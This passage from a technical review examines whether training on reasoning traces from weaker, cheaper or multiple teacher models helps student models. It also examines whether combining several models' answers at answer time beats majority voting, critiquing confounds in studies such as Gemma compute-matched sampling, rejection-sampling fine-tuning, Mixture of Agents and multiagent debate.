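The 9B model solved 27% of the questions with a single attempt. At that rate, three attempts produce an average of 0.81 correct solutions per question. If they cover 43% of the questions, that is 1.88 correct solutions per solved question. This matches the 86% advantage in the table, because the 27B model's single attempt gives one correct solution for each question it solves. Thirty attempts by the 9B model produce 8.1 correct solutions per question, or 11.5 per solved question at 70.7% coverage, which is close to the 11 distinct solutions that Bansal and colleagues report.

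Diversity in this study is little more than a count of correct solutions. About 11 of every 11.5 correct solutions were distinct, so generating more of them raised diversity almost automatically. The measure covers only one source model and cannot separate variety from quantity.

At the large budget, the 9B model produced roughly 58,000 distinct correct solutions to MATH problems and the 27B model roughly 24,000. Both models used the same amount of computation, but the 9B model's dataset was about two and a half times as large.

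### The gain for the stronger student

The researchers fine-tuned three students on each dataset, giving a student the same number of updates in both cases. The table shows how much higher each student's accuracy was with the 9B data than with the 27B data, in relative terms:

| Student | MATH, small budget | MATH, large budget | GSM8K, small budget | GSM8K, large budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
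| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The last row is the weak-to-strong case. The 27B student was larger than its 9B teacher and, by the same arithmetic as above, solved about 32% of the MATH training problems in one attempt, compared with 27% for the teacher. It still learned more from the teacher's solutions than from its own.

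The gains are small in absolute terms. If the 27B student scored 40% on MATH with its own data, a relative gain of 4.3% would be 1.7 points, or about nine more correct answers out of 500. The standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, or somewhat less in a paired comparison. Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the weak data, which is the evidence for a real effect, but they are not independent because the students share training sets and tests.

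The 27B student's gain also did not fully carry over to Functional MATH, a variant of the benchmark. Its accuracy there was about the same with either dataset, except for a 2% relative gain when the most common of its eight answers was used as the final answer. The two smaller students kept their gains. In a programming experiment with only 324 training problems, the 27B student did about equally well with either dataset at the small budget.

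The fixed number of updates may have put the 27B student's own data at a disadvantage. At the large budget, the student trained on 192,000 examples, counting repeats, which is about three passes over the weak data or eight over its own. The researchers limited the risk of overfitting by saving ten versions of each student and keeping the one that did best on separate validation problems.

### Why the weak data helped

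When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per question from each model, all three students did better with the 27B model's solutions than with the 9B model's. This is strong evidence that the 9B model's advantage came from needing less compute per solution and not from anything special in its reasoning. The datasets were still unequal, because the 9B model was less accurate and produced about 2,000 correct solutions, compared with about 2,400 from the 27B model. A comparison with equal numbers of correct solutions to the same questions would show whether a weaker model's solutions are less useful for training than a stronger model's.

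Making more attempts helps both by solving more questions and by producing more solutions to each. To separate these effects, the researchers made three datasets from the 9B model's work: one with a single attempt per question, one with all the correct solutions from thirty attempts, and one with only one correct solution per solved question from the same thirty attempts. All three student models did best with the full dataset, next best with one solution per solved question, and worst with the single attempt.

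Both coverage and additional solutions therefore contributed. But cutting the solutions per problem from about eleven to one also shrank the dataset from about 58,000 examples to 5,300, so accuracy could have dropped because the data contained fewer methods of solution or because it contained less text. The rewording control and the two-by-two design described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

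Higher coverage can look like complementary knowledge. The 9B model solved this equation at least once in thirty attempts, while the 27B model failed in all ten of its own:

$$\frac{2-n}{n+1} + \frac{2n-4}{2-n} = 1$$

The second fraction always equals −2, so the first must be 3 and $n = -1/4$. Ten failures do not mean that the larger model could not find this step. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 4% chance of failing thirty times in a row. Giving the 27B model thirty attempts would have tested this directly.

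Extra attempts at each question mattered more when there were fewer questions. With only 500 MATH training problems, the weaker model's data at the large budget gave relative gains of 12.9% for the 7B student, 11.4% for the 9B student and 5.1% for the 27B student.

Mixing the two sources did not help the strong student. The researchers combined fifteen solutions from the 9B model with five from the 27B model, which took the same computation as thirty weak solutions. The mixture covered 68.8% of the questions, slightly fewer than the weak data alone. The 7B and 27B students did worse with it, and the 9B student did slightly better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a student may find two styles harder to learn than one. A simpler explanation is that the mixture had about 30% fewer correct solutions than the weak data. The two source models are also closely related, since both are Gemma2 models,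 so this was a mild test of source diversity.

### The need for an answer key

The advantage of the weaker Gemma model's data depended on using known answers to filter out wrong solutions. Over 65% of each model's solutions were wrong, and students trained on all of them did slightly better with the 27B data. Using another language model to judge the solutions reduced the share of wrong ones to about 25%, but students still did slightly better with the 27B data. That data also had the better judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the weak data to keep the costs comparable.

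Without a filter, training on more solutions per question can make the student worse. A repeat of the experiment used solutions from two Gemini models, Pro and Flash, matched by price. An output token from Pro cost 35 times as much as one from Flash, so the price of one Pro solution bought 35 Flash solutions. Without filtering, the 7B and 9B students did better with five Flash solutions per question than with 35, perhaps because the larger set contained more wrong ones. Students trained on the Flash data still did better than those trained on the Pro data, with or without a filter. Fewer than half of the Gemini solutions were wrong before filtering.

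With an answer key, the Flash data raised accuracy by 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9% for the 7B, 9B and 27B students, relative to the Pro data. Flash produced a correct answer to 81% of the questions in 35 attempts at each, compared with 61.1% for Pro in one attempt. Five Flash solutions per question, which together cost a seventh as much as one Pro solution, still gave gains of 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%. These effects are larger than in the Gemma experiment, but they come from comparing two teachers, neither of which was the student. The price of a model's output also need not reflect the computation used to produce it.

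### Counting different solutions instead of traces

Sampling many solutions, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest predates the compute-matched comparison. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named one version of this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They are a different group from the Yuan and colleagues cited in earlier sections. Their study partly separated the effect of the number of traces from the effect of the number of distinct traces.

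The researchers first fine-tuned several LLaMA models on the GSM8K reference solutions. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every training question. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Order mattered, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. They then added the remaining solutions to the reference ones and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the combined set.

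Of 100 solutions by the smallest model, about 53 were correct, but these contained only about five distinct lists of equations. Training on all the correct solutions worked about as well as training on only the distinct ones, and the smaller set was slightly better for three of the four models. Ten times as many traces therefore brought no benefit when the added traces repeated the same calculations. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the Gemma experiment, because the number of traces increased while the variety of calculations stayed the same.

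Variety is expensive to get from one model. The number of distinct solutions by the smallest model rose slowly with the number of attempts:

| Attempts per question | Distinct correct solutions |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 2.20 |
| 25 | 2.93 |
| 50 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 5.25 |

Accuracy mostly rose as well, but by less with each doubling. Yuan and colleagues therefore pooled the solutions of several models and removed duplicates again. Four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters together supplied 12.84 distinct solutions per question. Adding a 33-billion-parameter model raised this only to 13.65. The accuracies on GSM8K were:

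| Student | Reference solutions only | With its own solutions | With all five models' solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 57.9 |

Every other model in the pool was stronger than the smallest student, so that student's large gain is partly ordinary learning from better teachers. LLaMA2-13B, which was stronger than all the others except the 33B model, gained only half a point more with the pool's solutions than with its own alone.

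The 33B student is the clearest weak-to-strong case. The other four models were all smaller and less accurate, yet the pool raised the student's score by 3.4 points over training on its own solutions. This gain is a little under two standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples. Yuan and colleagues report that the four-model pool was also better for this student than its own solutions. Sampling the four smaller models took about as much computation as sampling the 33B model alone, so this is an early comparison at a roughly equal budget.

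The 33B model's own solutions were an unusually poor baseline. The model solved the training questions 89% of the time but produced only 2.78 distinct solutions per question on average, apparently because it had memorised the reference solutions. At a higher sampling temperature, it produced 4.77 per question. A student trained on those solutions would have been a fairer comparison, but Yuan and colleagues did not report results for one. They found that the four-model pool did not improve a 65B student.

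The pool had four times as many attempts as a single model, so some of its variety comes from the extra attempts. For the smallest model, doubling the attempts from 50 to 100 multiplied the number of distinct solutions by 1.33, to 5.25. If each further doubling had the same effect, 400 attempts would give about 9.3, compared with the pool's 12.84. On this rough estimate, about half of the increase from 5.25 to 12.84 came from making more attempts and the rest from using different models.

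A more recent method keeps some of the traces that rejection sampling discards. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) join incorrect traces to a correct one, with prompts to reflect in between, so that each example shows mistakes followed by a recovery. They include more errors when the teacher fails often and in different ways. Training on these examples consistently gave better results on several mathematics benchmarks than training on correct traces alone. The joined examples are also longer, so the gains may come from practice at recovering from mistakes, from the additional text, or from both.

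### Equal numbers of examples

Guha and colleagues fixed the number of training examples instead of the computation. Their usual student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and their teachers were far more capable, so the results are about how to choose a strong teacher. The results still show that a less accurate teacher can be better than a more accurate one, even when it supplies no more examples.

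The best teacher was QwQ-32B, although it is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and scored 9, 8 and 23 points lower on three of the benchmarks. When trained on mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2 across all eight benchmarks with QwQ as its teacher and 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1. When trained on programming questions, it averaged 44.2 and 42.3. These differences are several times their standard errors. Unlike in the Gemma experiment, the less accurate teacher did not supply more training examples, so a teacher's usefulness must depend on more than its accuracy.

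The amount of text may still have differed, and this can greatly affect the results. In a separate test, Guha and colleagues removed the self-correcting passages from 12,000 reasoning traces, keeping the number of examples the same. The average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Removing those passages changed both the content and the length of the traces, so the test does not separate their effects.

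Extra answers from the same teacher had a small effect. The science results mentioned earlier came from data without duplicate questions. When the researchers left the duplicates in, the student averaged 35.5 with one answer per question and 35.7 with sixteen. For mathematics, four answers per question worked best and sixteen came second. The researchers used sixteen in the final dataset to make it easier to scale up.

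Variety in the questions did not help by itself. With programming questions from the single best source, the student averaged 39.9. It averaged 41.3 with the best two sources, 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. The researchers added sources in order of how well each had worked alone, so each new source was less useful than the ones before it. DeepSeek-R1 answered all the questions, so the experiment shows the risk of diluting good data but does not test mixing teachers. The same problem would arise, though, if a developer added progressively weaker models to a pool of teachers.

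Whether filtering helped also depended on the student. On an earlier version of the dataset, removing answers that failed verification lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Filtering mattered much more in the Gemma experiment, where most solutions were wrong.

The choice of teacher made a large difference even with only 1,000 questions. Guha and colleagues compared existing answers to the same questions, and the student scored 95.4% on MATH-500 when trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, 93.0% on Gemini's and 87.0% on Claude 3.7's.

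### Several teachers and one student

The twelve-teacher puzzle experiment described earlier came close to isolating the effect of source diversity, though most of its teachers were larger than the students. Other recent studies with several teachers also vary factors besides the source of the traces.

The multi-teacher pipeline in *TelecomGPT-R1* also matched teachers to questions, and it changed how the teachers wrote and checked their reasoning as well. Python code checked the mathematical traces, and the traces about network faults followed a set of diagnostic rules step by step.

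The paper attributes the same gain to these specialised methods in one passage and to teacher diversity in another. The student has 9 billion parameters, but the paper does not name the teachers, so it is also unclear whether any were weaker. A fairer test would have several teachers use one generic prompt, or a single teacher use the specialised methods.

In *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces from four larger teachers, which had 32 to 72 billion. They chose the teachers for their strong reasoning. Their method adjusts how much the student learns from each teacher on each question. It gives more weight to a trace that makes the right answer more probable to the student, resembles the other teachers' traces, and is not too unfamiliar.

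The weights sometimes favoured less capable teachers. On MATH problems, the student at first learned mostly from Qwen2.5-72B, the less capable reasoner, and later shifted towards QwQ-32B. On the easier GSM8K problems, it continued to favour the simpler solutions of general-purpose models. This is consistent with the idea that a student's ability to learn from a trace matters as well as the trace's quality.

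On MATH-500, the 7B student scored 82.7% with this method and 82.2% with an existing method that uses several traces from one teacher. The 8B student scored 53.6% and 53.0%, respectively. Each difference is about three questions. The 1.5B student scored 56.2%, below another multi-teacher method's 58.1%. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, where the 7B student scored 46.4%, against 26.8% with the single-teacher method. That gain may not come from having four teachers, because Cui and colleagues kept the original settings for the existing methods, so the teachers and the amount of data could also differ.

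They also compared their adaptive weights with a direct average of the teachers, which did worse and gave less stable results. This supports the way they combine teachers, but it doesn't show that four teachers are better than one with the same number of traces.

Tripling the number of traces by adding sources can have almost no effect. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MEML-GRPO*, trained small students on the reference solutions, on traces from DeepSeek-R1, on traces from Doubao-1.5-thinking, or on all three together. In the combined version, the prompt told the student which source to imitate. The researchers then tested each style separately and averaged the accuracy over three benchmarks:

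| Student | Style of answer | Trained on that source only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reference solutions | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Doubao | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reference solutions | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Doubao | 49.0 | 50.5 |

The average change is half a point. The reference solutions already covered every question, so the other sources could add only different methods. The labels in the prompt may also have led the student to keep the three styles apart instead of combining what they had in common. Both students were much smaller than the two models that wrote traces for them, and a larger student might have made better use of the variety.

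Jia and colleagues obtained larger gains when they added reinforcement learning that let learning in one style carry over to the others. That procedure also trained the student on reference solutions to questions it kept getting wrong, so the larger gains can't be attributed to variety in the original traces alone.

### When small teachers do better with less data

The best teacher can also depend on how much data the student has. Park, Yeom and Lee (2026), in *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*, studied this with image classifiers on CIFAR-100, as in the reversed-distillation experiments. The teachers were two versions of the same network. The large one was 79.7% accurate, and the small one, with about 1/63 as many parameters, was 67.4% accurate. The student, ResNet18, was between them in size.

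With 90% of the training images, the student scored 78.8% after learning from the large teacher and 75.3% after learning from the small one. With 10% of the images, it scored 46.9% with the large teacher and 62.5% with the small one. Both teachers labelled the same number of images, so a difference in the number of labels cannot explain the small teacher's 15.6-point lead. The large teacher became the better one when the student had about half of the images.

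The small teacher spread more of its probability over related categories, while the large one gave the right answer a higher probability. To find out what helped, the researchers separated each teacher's ranking of the categories from the sizes of its scores, then combined one teacher's ranking with the other's scores.

With 10% of the images, giving the large teacher the small teacher's scores raised the student's accuracy by 8.2 points, and giving it the small teacher's ranking of the categories raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Making both changes produced the full 15.6 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the small teacher's advantage therefore came from its less confident scores, and some came from how it ranked the categories.

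This explanation does not directly apply to training on written reasoning. A student that imitates a finished trace is trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, without the probabilities of the alternatives. The result has a closer parallel in on-policy distillation, where the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. The Gemma students also gained more from weak data when they had only 500 problems, but the smaller teacher in that experiment supplied three attempts for every one from the larger teacher, so the larger amount of data is still the simpler explanation.

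## Combining several models' answers at answer time

A developer can use weaker models without training anything by collecting several answers to each new question and having one model write a final answer from them. Mixture of Opinions includes this step, and studies of answer-time methods help estimate how much of its gain could come from the extra answers. These studies also test whether answers from different models are more useful than repeated answers from one.

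### Mixture of Agents

Mixture of Agents lowered both students' accuracy when Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline, but its inventors had tested it with much larger models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arrange the models in layers. (This is not the group that measured informativeness in on-policy distillation.) Every model in the first layer, called a proposer, answers the question independently. A prompt then lists the question and all the answers, warns that some may be biased or incorrect, and asks for a single better response. If $x_1$ is the question and $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$, the input to the next layer is

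$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{prompt}\big(x_1;\ A_{i,1}(x_i),\ \dots,\ A_{i,n}(x_i)\big)$$

In the last layer, a single model called the aggregator writes the final answer. With six proposers and an aggregator, each question takes seven model calls, and a second layer of six raises this to thirteen.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of real use. A judge based on GPT-4 estimates the probability that it would prefer a model's response to GPT-4's own, and a correction removes the judge's bias toward long answers. The resulting win rate measures preference, not correct reasoning. Six open models arranged in three layers had a win rate of 65.1%, compared with 51.3% for the best of the six alone and 57.5% for GPT-4o.

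To find out whether variety mattered, Wang and colleagues gave the aggregator either one answer from each of several models or several answers from one model:

| Answers in the prompt | From different models | From one model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

This resembles the bottom row of the two-by-two design described earlier, but with prompts instead of training data. Using different models worked better than sampling one model repeatedly at every size, and Wang and colleagues concluded that varied proposers contribute significantly more.

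The comparison depends on which model supplied the repeated answers, which the paper does not name. It does report the score with each of the six models as the only proposer: 63.8% for WizardLM, 60.6% for Llama-3-70B, 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B, 55.1% for dbrx, 54.8% for Mixtral and 53.3% for Qwen1.5-72B. The 56.7% in the table matches the score for Qwen1.5-110B, which was also the aggregator. The mixture scored 3.9 points more than the average of these six scores, but 2.5 points less than the score with WizardLM as the only proposer.

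### Six answers from the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that alternative by sampling six answers from WizardLM and giving them to the same Qwen1.5-110B aggregator. The win rate was 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture. This was about the same as the three-layer mixture's 65.4%, but took seven model calls instead of thirteen.

Wang and colleagues reported 61.3% for what appears to be the same mixture, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than 6.6 points, but its direction agrees with their own WizardLM result. Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier study reached the opposite conclusion because it drew its repeated samples from a worse proposer, and the matching 56.7% supports this.

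The result also held when the aggregator picked an existing response instead of writing a new answer. Qwen1.5-110B scored 60.2% when it picked the most consistent of WizardLM's six responses and 53.8% when it picked from the mixture's six.

The winning system still used two models, WizardLM to write the candidate answers and Qwen to combine them. Another test used one model for both jobs. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 76.7% alone and 78.5% when it combined four of its own answers, and another version of Gemma-2 went from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller than the 12.6 points WizardLM's answers gained when Qwen combined them, but the Gemma models also started from a much higher score.

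Tests with right and wrong answers gave a similar picture. Li and colleagues used three models of different strengths: the general-purpose Qwen2-7B, a DeepSeek model for programming and Qwen2-Math-7B. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; CRUX, which asks what a short Python function returns or what input it received; and MATH. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator:

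| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Six answers from the best model | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| The same, with the best model as aggregator | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

The six answers from one model beat every mixture on every test, though on MMLU only by 0.11 points. On MATH, neither approach was worth the computation. The best mixture did worse than one answer from the mathematics model, and even that model's own combination of its answers added only 0.23 points. (Its short context window limited it to three shortened answers there.)

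This comparison assumes that the developer knows which model is best for each question. Mixing models can help when questions from all three tests arrive unlabeled. The programming model had the best average across the tests, and combining six of its answers scored 59.69%. Combining three of its answers with three from the mathematics model scored 60.04%. The mixture gained 4.24 points on MATH and 0.57 on MMLU but lost 3.75 on CRUX. The overall gain of 0.35 points is well within the sampling error, although it grows to 0.71 when the tests are weighted to keep CRUX, where scores varied most, from dominating.

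The fairest test of variety uses two models of nearly equal accuracy, because mixing them does not lower the average quality of the answers. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.40% and Qwen2-7B scored 66.16%. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, six Llama answers gave a score of 71.27%, six Qwen answers gave 69.01%, and three of each gave 70.73%. The mixture scored 0.6 points above the average of the two unmixed versions and 0.5 below the better one, but on a test of 3,000 questions both differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The difference between the two unmixed versions was larger, with the aggregator scoring higher when given Llama's answers than when given its own. Another model's answers may have been more useful to it, or Llama's six answers may have been more varied than Qwen's.

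In another test, the aggregator first worked through 30 of Qwen's own answers in small groups. Adding Llama's answers then raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding answers from the DeepSeek model, which was about five points less accurate on MMLU, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%.

### What a regression over 70 mixtures can show

Li and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature of their mixtures, which gave them about 70 combinations for each test. They measured the quality of a mixture, $q$, by the average accuracy of its six proposers, and its diversity, $d$, by the Vendi score. This score starts from a table of how similar each response is to each other one. With $\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalues of that table after dividing it by the number of responses, the score is

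$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

It can be read as the effective number of different responses. Six identical responses score 1, and six with nothing in common score 6. The researchers then fitted the aggregator's accuracy $t$ with

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

after rescaling $q$ and $d$ so that one unit of each is one standard deviation among the mixtures:

| | Quality ($\alpha$) | Diversity ($\beta$) | Variance explained |
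|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

On MATH, a mixture with one standard deviation more diversity and the same quality would score about 2.8 points higher. If its quality also fell by one standard deviation, it would score 1.9 points lower. This explains how diversity can help even though most mixtures score below the best model.

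The coefficients do not show that quality is generally more important than diversity, because they are measured per standard deviation, which depends on the spread among these mixtures. Quality varied a lot here because the three models differed greatly in accuracy, scoring 53.8%, 53.8% and 69.6% on MATH. If the models were equally accurate, quality would hardly vary, and diversity might account for most of the differences between mixtures.

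$\beta$ also doesn't measure the benefit of using different models. A higher temperature can raise the Vendi score of six answers from one model, and the regression doesn't distinguish this from variety that comes from mixing models. The quality coefficient is also weak evidence of what the aggregator does, because even an aggregator that copied a random proposer's answer would do better with better proposers.

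The 70 data points are not fully independent, because they reuse the same three models, the same questions and mostly the same aggregator. The stated uncertainties (0.2 to 0.5 points) are therefore probably too small. Giving more weight to the best proposers when measuring quality raised the share of variance explained from 77% to as much as 90% on MMLU, but lowered it on MATH. At least in some settings, the aggregator seems to depend mainly on its best inputs, so a poor proposer may do less harm than its effect on average quality suggests.

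### Models trained to combine answers

The methods most similar to Mixture of Opinions (MoO) train a model to write a solution after reading several attempts. Unlike the MoO study, two of the papers on these methods also report results for a majority vote over the same attempts.

In *CoT-based Synthesizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated training data in two steps. First, Llama3-8B wrote candidate solutions to each training problem. Then the much larger Llama3.1-70B analyzed the candidates and wrote a new solution. The large model tried up to 50 times per problem, and the researchers kept only the attempts that reached the right answer. If all the candidates were wrong, the researchers told the large model so and had it try again. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the resulting 295,000 examples, which came from 12,000 MATH problems.

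They tested this synthesizer on five candidates from each of seven models, including GPT-4o. The average accuracies were:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer | 85.9 | 55.2 |
| Majority vote over five | 88.4 | 60.8 |
| Untrained Llama3-8B combines them | 84.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama3-8B trained on benchmark answers | 86.6 | 52.2 |
| Trained synthesizer | 89.3 | 62.6 |
| Untrained Llama3.1-70B combines them | 89.8 | 63.4 |

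The trained synthesizer beat the vote by 0.9 and 1.8 points. It also improved the answers of a much more capable model, GPT-4o, which scored 62.5% on MATH-500 with one answer, 68.7% with a vote and 72.8% when the 8-billion-parameter synthesizer combined its answers. The larger untrained model did slightly better on average than the trained synthesizer, so training mainly allowed a small model to combine answers about as well as a larger one already could.

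The method in the fourth row is the most similar to MoO, because its training target was the benchmark's own answer, with no analysis of the candidates. On MATH-500, it scored 8.6 points below the vote and 3 points below a single answer. It beat both when the candidates came from Llama3-8B itself, scoring 33.6% compared with 32.4% for the vote and 24.2% for a single answer. MoO's student was usually better than its advisers, so this average does not predict how MoO would have compared with a vote. But it shows that fine-tuning on reference answers with candidates in the prompt does not always beat a vote.

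The vote can be right only if at least one candidate is. In one run with Llama3-8B's candidates, the synthesizer solved 188 of the 500 problems and the vote solved 162. Of the 26 additional problems, 16 had exactly one correct candidate, one had two, and nine had none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the nine to the synthesizer combining sound steps from flawed solutions. It may also have solved some of them on its own, since it had trained extensively on MATH. Testing it without candidates would show how many.

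*The Majority is not always right* uses reinforcement learning to train AggLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads eight solutions and is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. The training set combined all the hard cases, where the majority answer was wrong, with half as many easy cases, where it was right. Training on only the hard cases barely changed the average from before training, and including every easy case removed most of the gain.

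Averaged over four mathematics contests with 30 problems each, the results for two sources of candidates were:

| Method | Candidates from a 1.7B model | Candidates from an 8B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer | 33.0 | 57.8 |
| Majority vote over eight | 42.4 | 65.3 |
| Untrained 1.7B model combines them | 41.5 | 65.7 |
| AggLM combines them | 46.5 | 68.9 |

AggLM beat the vote on all four contests with both sets of candidates. Its lead was largest when few candidates agreed. The two methods used nearly the same amount of computation, because an AggLM answer was about a third as long as an ordinary solution. On three of the contests, AggLM with eight candidates beat the vote with sixteen.

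However, poor candidates can limit an aggregator's accuracy. In a third test, the candidates came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its extended reasoning turned off, and only 7.9% were right. AggLM raised this to 19.9%, compared with 12.4% for the vote. But the model it started from solved 33.0% of the same problems when it reasoned at length without candidates. The prompt asked AggLM to use the candidates as starting points, and it might have solved more problems by ignoring them.

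*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) later extended this approach by using reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select one candidate instead of writing a new answer. The model consistently outperformed majority voting. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the two stages, generating candidates and combining them, together. They rewarded the candidates as a set if at least one was right, which encouraged the model to try different approaches, and rewarded the combined answer only if it was correct. A trained aggregator is also useful where a vote is impossible. *KARL* (2026) notes that voting suits answers such as names and numbers, while other tasks need a model that reads all the attempts and writes one response.

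### Keeping copies of one model different

The trained aggregators above all worked with candidates from one model at a time. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to create variety by training copies of one model on different data. In a procedure called debate, three copies answer a question, read a summary of each other's answers, and revise their own, and a majority vote over the revised answers decides the result.

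The vote also replaces an answer key during training. Each copy that writes first answers trains on those of its own answers that matched the vote. Separate copies, the critics, train on their own revisions, including some that changed a wrong first answer to the voted one. In the single-agent control, one model trains on the matching answers and then debates identical copies of itself.

With 500 training questions and one round of training, the scores on 500 of the easier MATH problems were:

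| Model | Single-agent training | Separate copies, no trained critics | Separate copies and critics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |

The full method beat the control by 2.0 to 5.0 points, with standard errors of about 2 points on each score. As the middle column shows, training separate copies to write first answers did no better than training one model, and the advantage appeared only with the trained critics. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied answers, but after one round, practice at revising answers may have mattered more.

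Variety better explains the results over several rounds. Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% in five rounds of the full method, and Mistral rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single-agent version stopped improving after the first round and then got worse, as its answers became more alike. Raising its sampling temperature did not close the gap, so added randomness did not adequately replace separate training. However, the full method also used critics in every round, and all its answers came from models trained from the same starting model.

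### A small model inside a larger model's reasoning

In the methods described so far, one model reads another's finished attempts. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model and a larger one instead take turns writing a single chain of reasoning, and the larger model then gives the final answer.

The developer trains only the small model, pairing it with a frozen copy of itself. Reinforcement learning rewards the small model's contributions when the copy's final answer is correct. The developer then replaces the copy with a stronger model, without training either model further. The two models exchange ordinary text, so they can come from different model families.

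In the more controlled experiment, the helper was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the stronger model had 4 billion. Each test had 128 questions:

| Helper for the 4B model | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Trained with a partner | 96.1 | 82.8 |

The first two helpers made the stronger model worse, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had made the second helper better at mathematics when it worked alone. Training the helper with a partner removed the harm but brought little improvement. With the final helper, the stronger model answered one fewer mathematics question and two more reasoning questions correctly than it did without a helper. The researchers had used these same questions to choose among saved versions of the helper.

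Larger models produced clearer gains on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The helper, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters, and its partner, Inkling, has 975 billion. Together they succeeded in 81.6% of 288 attempts at 96 puzzles, compared with 78.1% for Inkling alone, a difference of ten attempts. The same helper raised accuracy by 11.5 points for Kimi-K2.6 and by 5.2 or 17.7 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, depending on its reasoning setting.

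Part of the improvement for Kimi and Nemotron may come from how the program ended the shared reasoning. When that reasoning reached its length limit, the program closed it and requested an answer, while a model working alone had to stop reasoning and answer without that prompt. Liang and colleagues do not report results for an untrained helper in these larger tests, which would show how much the helper's training contributed.

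### How much of the gain could come without training

The multiagent study includes the comparison that is missing from the MoO experiment, with and without training and with and without other answers in the prompt. These are the MATH scores for the single-agent version:

| Model | Untrained, alone | Untrained, with debate | Trained, alone | Trained, with debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
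| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 |

Debate without training produced 61% to 89% of the combined gain, and training without debate produced 21% to 41%. These shares overlap for some models because debate and training partly duplicate each other. In the Shapley calculation described earlier, debate accounts for 64% to 84% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore disappears when the trained model answers alone.

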